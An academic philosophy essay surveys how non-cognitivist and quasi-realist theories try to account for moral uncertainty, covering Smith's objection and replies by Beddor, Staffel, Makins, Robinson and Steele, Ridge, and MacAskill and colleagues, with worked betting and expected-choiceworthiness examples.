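Plans may provide such a difference. Someone can be completely settled on travelling to Edinburgh by train or by car and only be leaning towards the train. She is more settled on "train or car" than on the train, but she does not prefer "train or car" to the train, and her attitudes are not absurd. In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor proposes an account of this type, on which moral uncertainty is the degree to which a person plans to adopt reactive attitudes such as blame and resentment. He does so partly to explain what people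 mean when they say "I believe eating meat is wrong, but I might be mistaken". On his view, "I might be mistaken" expresses moral uncertainty, so quasi-realists who cannot explain moral uncertainty cannot explain this admission of fallibility either.

Replacing desires with plans raises again the doubt about whether the attitude comes in degrees. Being settled on going to Edinburgh also seems close to being confident that one will go. If degrees of planning obey the rules of probability only because they are, or closely follow, degrees of belief about what one will do, then the non-cognitivist is still relying on degrees of belief, and those beliefs are about the wrong subject. For example, someone who is 0.8 sure that eating meat is wrong may be quite sure that she will never blame anyone for it.

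### Whether the rules of probability apply

Beddor points out that people expect moral and non-moral credences to obey the same rules. Someone who is 0.8 confident that eating meat is wrong, for example, should be 0.2 confident that it is not. But it is doubtful that the strengths of desires must obey such rules, and unclear what a desire of degree 0.8 would be. Non-cognitivists can't just stipulate that being for obeys the rules. They have to explain why it is irrational to have attitudes that break the rules.

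Julia Staffel takes up this question in *Expressivism, Normative Uncertainty, and Arguments for Probabilism*. Probabilism is the view that a rational person's degrees of confidence obey the axioms of probability. There are three standard arguments for probabilism about ordinary beliefs, and some look easier than others to extend to normative uncertainty.

The Dutch book argument uses bets. Suppose someone is 0.8 confident that eating meat is wrong and 0.4 confident that it is not, and values bets accordingly. She will pay 80p for a ticket worth £1 if eating meat is wrong and 40p for a ticket worth £1 if it is not. Exactly one ticket wins, so she pays £1.20 to get £1 back. She loses 20p either way, so it doesn't matter that nobody can settle which ticket wins. The difficulty is connecting being for with betting. A person who is strongly for blaming meat-eaters has no evident reason to pay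 80p for the first ticket unless she is also confident that it will win, and that confidence is what the non-cognitivist set out to explain.

Representation theorems show that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, she chooses as if she had probabilities and were maximising expected value. Non-cognitivists can accept preferences as a starting point because preferences are already desire-like. But the theorems show only that she can be described this way, not that her degrees of being for blaming are the probabilities in the description.

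The accuracy argument seems hardest to adapt. One way to measure inaccuracy is to add the squares of the credences' distances from the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For the same credences of 0.8 and 0.4, the total is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 if eating meat is wrong, and 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 if it is not. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3, which sum to 1, score 0.18 and 0.98, so they are closer to the truth in both cases. This is a good reason to avoid 0.8 and 0.4 if one's attitude is supposed to match the facts, but desires are not supposed to do that. A quasi-realist can say that moral judgements are true or false in a minimal sense, but she still has to explain why being for should be stronger the closer something is to being true. Intentions are more promising, because an intention succeeds when a person carries it out. Simon Goldstein has extended arguments of this kind to degrees of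 intention.

Even a complete account of certitude would leave other attitudes, such as hope, unexplained. Shiller mentions someone who lies to spare a spouse distress and afterwards hopes that lying was right. A person can also hope that lying was wrong without hoping that anybody is or would be blamed for it, so expressivists who treat moral judgements as attitudes towards blaming can't explain moral hopes as hopes about blaming. Cognitivists can say that belief, doubt and hope are different attitudes towards the same moral proposition. Shiller leaves open whether non-cognitivists could find a similar explanation, but being for doesn't provide one.

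### Moral doubt as ambivalence

Makins thinks non-cognitivists conceded too early to Smith that ordinary desires need supplementing. Smith assumed that at any one moment a desire varies only in strength. Psychologists once made a similar assumption when they measured attitudes on a single scale from negative to positive. In 1972 K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the positive and negative sides separately, and it turned out that people can have strong positive and negative feelings about the same thing. A single scale would put them in the middle, along with people who have no feelings about it.

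Makins illustrates this with Leontius, a man in Plato's *Republic* who badly wants to look at some corpses he passes, but is also disgusted and covers his eyes. Leontius is ambivalent, which Makins defines as having motivating reasons for two options and being unable to take both. The stronger and more closely balanced these reasons are, the more ambivalent the person is.

On this account, importance is the strength of the attitude, and low certitude is a high degree of ambivalence. Makins checks that ambivalence does what Smith requires. It comes in degrees, and it can change as a person reflects, which gives robustness. It also weakens motivation. If Leontius wanted to look at a sunset as much as he wants to look at the corpses, and had no contrary attitude towards looking at the sunset, he would be more strongly moved to look at it. Makins cites studies of diet, smoking and recreational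 drug use in which people's attitudes predicted their behaviour less well when they were more ambivalent.

Makins's main example is a student who asked Jean-Paul Sartre for advice during the Second World War. The student wanted to join the Free French Forces and avenge his brother, but he also felt bound to stay with his mother, who had no other surviving child. A cognitivist would say that the student was unsure which he ought to do. Makins thinks "torn" describes the student's experience better, and being torn is unlike being unsure about tomorrow's weather.

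That may be the best description of the student, but the contrast with the weather also suggests that being torn and being unsure are different. Some invented cases separate them. Kaplan's measure of ambivalence was the total strength of the two sides minus the gap between them:

| Case | Strength for | Strength against | Ambivalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She is sure she ought to testify against her brother, and dreads it | 10 | 8 | 16 |
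| She has no idea whether it is wrong to kill wasps, and hardly cares | 1 | 1 | 2 |

On this account, the woman who is sure about testifying counts as far more ambivalent than the woman who has no idea about wasps. Makins does not commit himself to a formula, but he says that strong conflict makes for more ambivalence and that a person remains ambivalent when one side clearly outweighs the other. He could respond by letting certitude depend only on the balance between the two sides, ignoring their strength. This would give the right result for the wasps, where the two sides are equal. But it would give the wrong result for the witness, because her two sides are nearly equal too and she has no doubt about what she ought to do.

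Makins anticipates the complaint that people might have ambivalence as well as uncertainty. He answers that non-cognitivists only have to account for the structure that moral judgements actually have, and that a cognitivist who insists on a separate kind of uncertainty is assuming what she needs to show. This would be fair if cognitivism were the only evidence for the separate kind, but the case of the witness is evidence too. The student's case would also be evidence if someone he trusted completely had told him he ought to stay, because he would no longer have been unsure but would probably have been just as torn. Ridge used Tom's baldness to argue that hesitation need not be uncertainty, and the same is true of inner conflict.

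Makins also notes that uncertainty makes a choice difficult only when it gives a person conflicting reasons. If I am unsure whether it will rain, I have some reason to take an umbrella and some reason to leave it at home. But if I would want the umbrella in any weather, my uncertainty doesn't make the choice difficult. This explains why doubt and ambivalence so often occur together. But the doubt about rain causes the ambivalence about the umbrella, so the two can hardly be the same thing.

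Makins is willing to leave some cases out of his account. MacAskill and Ord describe an agent with a credence of 60 per cent in hedonic utilitarianism and 40 per cent in a non-consequentialist theory, and Makins replies that hardly anyone outside philosophy thinks like this. If some people do, he says, they misunderstand what moral judgements are, and non-cognitivists lose little by not accounting for them. Quasi-realists, whom he sets aside, would find this harder to accept because they want to show that ordinary moral doubt involves no mistake. People who have never assigned a percentage to a moral theory also have moral doubts, such as whether animals have rights.

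### Moral doubt as having several objectives

Robinson and Steele (2022), in *Moral uncertainty, noncognitivism, and the multi‐objective story*, also start from the idea that a person can be pulled in several directions. They argue that non-cognitivists should use a formal analogy between moral uncertainty and decisions with more than one moral objective. For example, a government might want both to reduce poverty and to preserve forests, but find that no policy is best for both.

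The analogy is easy to see if both kinds of decision use weighted sums. Suppose that Alice gives 0.6 to an impartial moral view and 0.4 to one that lets her favour herself:

| Option | Score on the impartial view (0.6) | Score on the partial view (0.4) | Weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy bed nets | 10 | 3 | 7.2 |
| Eat out | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |

The last column gives expected moral value if 0.6 and 0.4 are her credences in the two views. The same calculation gives the overall value of each option if the numbers are instead the weights she attaches to two objectives, helping people impartially and looking after her own life. On the most natural way of applying the analogy to Smith's problem, an objective's weight would play the role of certitude, and an option's score on that objective would play the role of importance.

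Weights that add up to 1 have an advantage over being for. They have a natural maximum, which a person reaches when she cares about one objective and no other. But the meaning of a weight depends on the scale of the scores. If Alice doubled every score on the impartial view and halved its weight relative to the other, her options would keep the same order, so her choices alone do not determine which part of her attitude is weight and which is score. A non-cognitivist who uses weights would therefore need to say what fixes the scale in order to keep certitude and importance apart, as Smith's problem requires.

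Having two objectives also differs from being unsure which of two objectives is right. Imagine Beth, who is certain that impartial help and her own life both matter, and gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Her weights are the same as Alice's, and she will make the same choice. But Alice thinks one of the two views may be mistaken and would like to find out which. Beth has nothing to find out, and she may feel no conflict if she is used to balancing the two. A non-cognitivist could try to distinguish them by saying that Alice's weights would change more easily if she reflected, but that is a difference in robustness, and Alice might remain unsure however much she reflected.

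## Betting behaviour, and whether moral uncertainty presupposes cognitivism

The replies so far accept Smith's demand for structure and look for something in a moral judgement, or added to it, that varies with certitude. Ridge (2018) rejects the demand. He argues that confidence is roughly a matter of what a person would risk on a judgement in various possible situations, which also depends on the rest of her mind. It is not part of the judgement in the way that strength is part of a desire. If this is what confidence about the weather is, a quasi-realist can say the same of confidence that lying is wrong.

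Ridge builds on Smith's remark that differences in confidence show up in how much people would bet when forced to choose. Tresan notes that Smith wavers over whether bets only measure confidence or determine what confidence is.

### Bets on moral questions

Ridge knew of only one earlier suggestion that quasi-realists could copy the realist's account of confidence, a remark by James Dreier on a philosophy blog in 2009. But Tresan had proposed it in 2003, in his commentary on Smith. One of his examples is a choice between two bets on tomorrow's weather:

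| Option | It rains | It does not rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on rain | $1 | Nothing |
| Bet against rain | Nothing | $50 |

Someone who prefers to bet on rain gives up a chance of $50 for a chance of $1. If she values money linearly, her credence in rain must be at least 50/51, or about 0.98. Tresan proposes replacing "it rains" with "pleasure is good in itself" and measuring her certitude in the same way.

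It is hard to imagine anyone offering this bet or paying out on it. Ridge reports Dreier as remarking that neither realists nor quasi-realists can really explain what it would be to win a bet on a fundamental moral claim. If Dreier is right, neither side has an advantage here, because neither can use bets to explain moral confidence.

Ridge thinks both can do better, because a bet in his sense doesn't require a bookmaker. Anyone who crosses a road is betting that the drivers will stop at the red light. The bet depends on how the person thinks the proposition affects the outcome, whether or not she is right. Tresan makes the same point with a choice between a bridge and a valley road. If a million dollars lies beyond the bridge, taking the valley road shows little confidence in the bridge only if the traveller believes the money is there.

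People have held beliefs that turn moral questions into bets of this kind. If someone believes that wrongdoers suffer in the afterlife and tells a lie, she is betting that lying is not wrong. Ridge suggests that an atheist may have a different stake, since she may want to do the right thing and believe that she will fail to do it if lying is wrong and she lies.

The stake must depend on whether lying is wrong, not just on some feature that the bettor thinks makes acts wrong. If a utilitarian cares only about increasing happiness, her choices show how confident she is that an act increases happiness, but not how confident she is that increasing happiness is right. Doubt of the second kind defeated the ideal adviser account.

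### What a gamble on lying would measure

Ridge imagines a choice between $500 for certain and a gamble that pays $1,000 if lying is wrong and $100 if it is not. He doesn't work out what the choice would show, but the calculation is short. Suppose a person is indifferent between the two, values money linearly, and has credence *c* that lying is wrong. Then

500 = 1,000*c* + 100(1 − *c*),

so *c* = 400/900, or about 0.44. She would take the gamble if she were any surer that lying is wrong, and the $500 if she were any less sure.

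Few people value money linearly, but Frank Ramsey showed in the 1920s how to measure credence without assuming that they do. His method starts with a proposition whose truth does not matter to the person in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. If she prefers $1,000 to $100 but does not mind whether she gets the larger sum on heads or on tails, her credence in heads is 0.5. If she is also indifferent between $500 for certain and a toss of the coin for $1,000 or $100, the value of $500 to her is halfway between the values of the other two sums. Her indifference over the gamble on lying then shows a credence of 0.5, not 0.44.

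This account avoids several of its predecessors' difficulties. The odds a person would accept yield a number between 0 and 1, so there is no need to find a maximum strength of desire. They yield the same sort of number for arithmetic as for ethics, so it is easy to compare how sure someone is of each. If depression halves how much a person cares about every payoff, their odds stay the same, and falling in love need not change them either.

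Ridge acknowledges that defining credence in terms of bets may be circular, because how much someone will stake on a proposition depends on her other credences, including her credence that she will get paid. Offering a bet can also change the credence it is meant to measure. Ridge gives almost no credence to the proposition that he will bang his head on the wall in the next minute, but he would give it more if he thought he would be paid for doing so. Moral credences can change in a similar way, since an atheist who came to believe in punishment after death might well revise some of her moral views.

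Ridge answers that anyone who explains credence through bets has these problems, whatever the credence is about. He does not commit to one theory of credence. On a view he traces to David Lewis and Donald Davidson, a person's credences are whatever the best overall interpretation of her choices ascribes to her. Others identify credences with dispositions to choose, or with the underlying state that explains those dispositions. Ridge thinks quasi-realists can accept any of these views. The only view they might not be able to accept is that credence is a basic property which nothing else explains, and he knows of nobody who holds it.

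### Wanting to do what is best

Smith also asked how confidence affects motivation, and here the betting account needs help. Tresan's choice between autonomy and pleasure shows why:

| Option | Autonomy is good | Autonomy is not good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the autonomy | 10 | 0 |
| Take the pleasure | 9 | 9 |

If a woman's credence that autonomy is good is below 0.9, she should choose the pleasure, even though she desires the autonomy more. Her betting dispositions do not explain how she could make that choice, because the choice is one of the things those dispositions consist in, so something else has to motivate her.

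Tresan adds a second-order desire, while Ridge adds a desire to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. This is a desire *de dicto*, as opposed to a desire *de re* for a particular thing the person takes to be good, such as pleasure.

In Ridge's example, Jones must choose between a pleasure and an achievement. He thinks they are equally good if they are good at all, but his credence is 0.9 that pleasure is good and 0.7 that achievement is good. He desires the two equally. If the two questions are independent, choosing the pleasure gives him a 0.07 chance (0.1 × 0.7) of missing what is best, and choosing the achievement gives him a 0.27 chance (0.9 × 0.3). So his desire to do what is best breaks the tie in favour of the pleasure, as common sense predicts.

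Ridge's next example works less well. Jones compares a life of pleasure with the life of a struggling artist, which he considers very slightly better if achievement is good. His credence that pleasure is good is 0.99, and his credence that achievement is good is 0.55. Ridge expects him to choose pleasure, on the grounds that the artist's life carries a much greater risk of missing what is best. But the artist's life is best if achievement is good, which has a probability of 0.55, so the life of pleasure has at most a 0.45 probability of being best. If Jones simply wanted to do what is best, he would choose the artist's life. In Tresan's case, the same desire would lead to choosing autonomy at any credence above 0.5.

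The obvious repair is a desire for goodness as such, in proportion to how much of it there is. Ridge could accept this, since he says that something roughly equivalent to the desire he describes would do. It gives the right result for Jones, but the desires for particular goods still interfere. Suppose that strengths of desire add up, and that the woman in Tresan's case wants goodness as such as much as she wants the particular goods. If her credence that autonomy is good is *c*, her desire for autonomy has a total strength of 10 + 10*c*, and her desire for pleasure has a total strength of 9 + 9. She therefore takes the autonomy whenever *c* is above 0.8, but the threshold should be 0.9. If her desire for goodness as such is ten times stronger, the threshold rises to 0.89. It gets close to 0.9 only when that desire is much stronger than her desires for the particular goods.

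This is awkward because Smith had argued in his 1994 book that it is a kind of fetish to be moved by rightness as such instead of by the particular things that are right. He was criticising the view that a moral judgement motivates only with the help of a separate desire to do what is right. Ridge responds that desires for particular goods remain primary, and that a rational person needs the desire to do what is right only when choosing between competing goods she is unequally sure of. It does seem natural for someone in doubt to want to get the answer right, whatever it is. But people are unequally sure of most of the things they value, so they would need this desire for a great many choices.

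A defender could say that common sense does not require an exact threshold of 0.9. Ridge thinks common sense is unclear about cases where confidence and importance conflict, except lopsided ones. That seems a reasonable reply to Smith, who asked only that people be more strongly moved by what they are surer of. It would not be enough for anyone who wants choices to follow expected value.

### What the reply assumes

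A bet on a moral question requires beliefs such as "if lying is wrong and I lie, I will be punished". Here "lying is wrong" is part of a conditional, so the quasi-realist needs a solution to the Frege–Geach problem before she can describe the bet. The desire to do what is right raises a similar problem, because a moral idea occurs inside a desire. Ridge assumes for the sake of argument that quasi-realists can solve both problems, and claims only that moral confidence then raises no further problem for them.

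Tresan anticipated Sepielli here. He concludes that if this is the only obstacle, Smith's objection just restates a problem that Blackburn and Gibbard had already worked on extensively.

The reply also depends on how degrees of confidence relate to all-out belief. Some philosophers think that believing something is just having a credence in it above some threshold, and others think that there are only credences. Ridge admits that it is hard to see how a quasi-realist could accept either view. Theories like Gibbard's, on which a moral judgement is a plan that settles what to do, are theories of all-out judgement. So the quasi-realist does better if all-out beliefs and credences both exist and neither reduces to the other. Lotteries give some independent reason to think so, since in a large enough lottery one can have a credence above any threshold short of 1 that each ticket will lose, while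 knowing that one will win. But Ridge grants that two separate systems for making decisions would be inefficient and might conflict.

For example, a woman might disapprove of lying as firmly as anyone, but accept odds that imply a credence of only 0.2 that lying is wrong. If her disapproval is her all-out judgement, she judges that lying is wrong while thinking it probably isn't. A cognitivist who identifies belief with high credence can rule this out from the start. A quasi-realist has to explain why disapproval and betting dispositions normally go together, although a cognitivist who separates belief from credence has a similar task.

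Bykvist, Björkholm and Olson (2020), in *Quasi-realism and normative certitude*, argue that Ridge's account faces severe difficulties that cognitivists do not. Ridge himself concedes that cognitivists have one advantage. If moral judgements are beliefs that differ from other beliefs only in content, then whatever explains confidence in general also explains moral confidence. Quasi-realists think that moral judgements are a very different kind of state, so they have to check that each of the best theories of credence can apply to that state.

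The check is easiest to pass if credence is just a pattern of choices, because then it doesn't matter what kind of state produces the pattern. It is harder if credence is the state that explains the choices. Ridge says that an expressivist can accept this second view too, by identifying a moral credence with whatever underlies the person's betting dispositions. But the expressivist must then say what that state is. If it is a desire, she again faces Smith's question about which feature of the desire varies with confidence. If it is an ordinary degree of belief, it is unclear what remains of non-cognitivism about moral uncertainty.

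### Choosing under moral uncertainty

*Moral Uncertainty* is mainly about what people should do when they are unsure which moral view is right, and MacAskill and colleagues spend only one chapter on metaethics. Their central rule tells a person to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where the choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. To find the expected choiceworthiness of an option *A*, she takes each moral theory *T*, multiplies her credence in it by the choiceworthiness it assigns to *A*, and adds up the results:

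EC(*A*) = C(*T*₁) × CW₁(*A*) + C(*T*₂) × CW₂(*A*) + …

The rule applies when the theories measure choiceworthiness in units that she can compare. C is certitude, and CW is importance.

One of their cases concerns Susan, a doctor who gives equal credence to the view that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and to the view that it has significant value. The book describes her three options in words. The numbers here are invented, with 0 for permissible, −1 for slightly wrong and −10 for extremely wrong:

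| Option | Chimpanzee welfare has no value (0.5) | It has significant value (0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | −10 | 0 | −5 |

Susan should choose B, although she is certain that it is slightly wrong. MacAskill and colleagues use the case to argue against the rule of choosing whatever is most likely to be permissible. That rule would lead her to choose A or C, as would the desire to do what is best in Ridge's account. Importance therefore matters even when her credences are equal. But if her credence that chimpanzee welfare has no value rises to 0.95, the expected choiceworthiness of A becomes −0.5 and she should choose A, so certitude matters even when the importance of each option stays the same.

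If Susan had to choose only once and could learn nothing beforehand, she would need only the products of credence and choiceworthiness. But if she can first find out which view is correct, she will pick A or C accordingly and do nothing wrong, which raises her prospects from −1 to 0. Beth, who is sure that both of her objectives matter, would gain nothing from such an inquiry. MacAskill and colleagues devote a later chapter to the value of moral information, and none of it would make sense without a credence separate from the value at stake.

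Their argument for the rule relies on a parallel between moral uncertainty and uncertainty about facts. People are uncertain about many kinds of proposition, such as necessary, contingent and biological ones, and nobody thinks that each kind needs its own theory of decision, so making an exception for moral propositions would be arbitrary. The parallel is convincing if moral confidence is the same thing as any other confidence, but much less convincing if it is the strength of a desire. Ridge's betting reply therefore fits the rule better than the other non-cognitivist accounts do.

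### Whether this makes cognitivism true

MacAskill and colleagues treat fundamental moral uncertainty as a fact that needs explaining, and think cognitivists can explain it easily. They admit that philosophers disagree about what degrees of belief are, and claim only that moral judgements give the cognitivist no special difficulty. They find serious faults in the accounts of Lenman, Ridge (2007) and Sepielli, but say they have shown only that the obstacles to a plausible non-cognitivist account are considerable, not that such an account is impossible. Their chapter does not discuss the betting reply, which Ridge published two years before the book appeared, so they criticise a theory he had already abandoned.

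One might conclude from this that moral uncertainty entails cognitivism, that it is neutral between cognitivism and expressivism, or that it favours cognitivism without proving it.

To show that moral uncertainty entails cognitivism, one would need the premise that only beliefs could have the two quantities and also behave as certitude does. Smith tried to supply that premise with the argument from structure. Objections to particular accounts do not establish it, because they do not rule out accounts that nobody has yet proposed. The expected choiceworthiness rule does not establish it either. It requires credences and values that vary separately, but it does not specify what kind of mental state a credence is, so a non-cognitivist who could explain credences could use the rule.

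On Ridge's view, if quasi-realists can solve the Frege–Geach problem, make sense of moral bets, and distinguish all-out judgement from credence, then moral uncertainty is no harder for them than for anyone else.

The Frege–Geach problem seems unlikely to be the only difficulty left, given the questions about all-out belief and about what moves a person to act on her confidence. Moral uncertainty therefore still gives some support to cognitivism, and how much depends on how good the non-cognitivist's prospects are of accounting for it. Suppose cognitivism guarantees that people can be more or less sure of fundamental moral claims, and there is an even chance that non-cognitivism can allow for this. Then the fact that people are more or less sure of such claims doubles the odds in favour of cognitivism. Someone who would otherwise have put the odds at three to one against cognitivism should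 put them at three to two against, and could reasonably remain a non-cognitivist.
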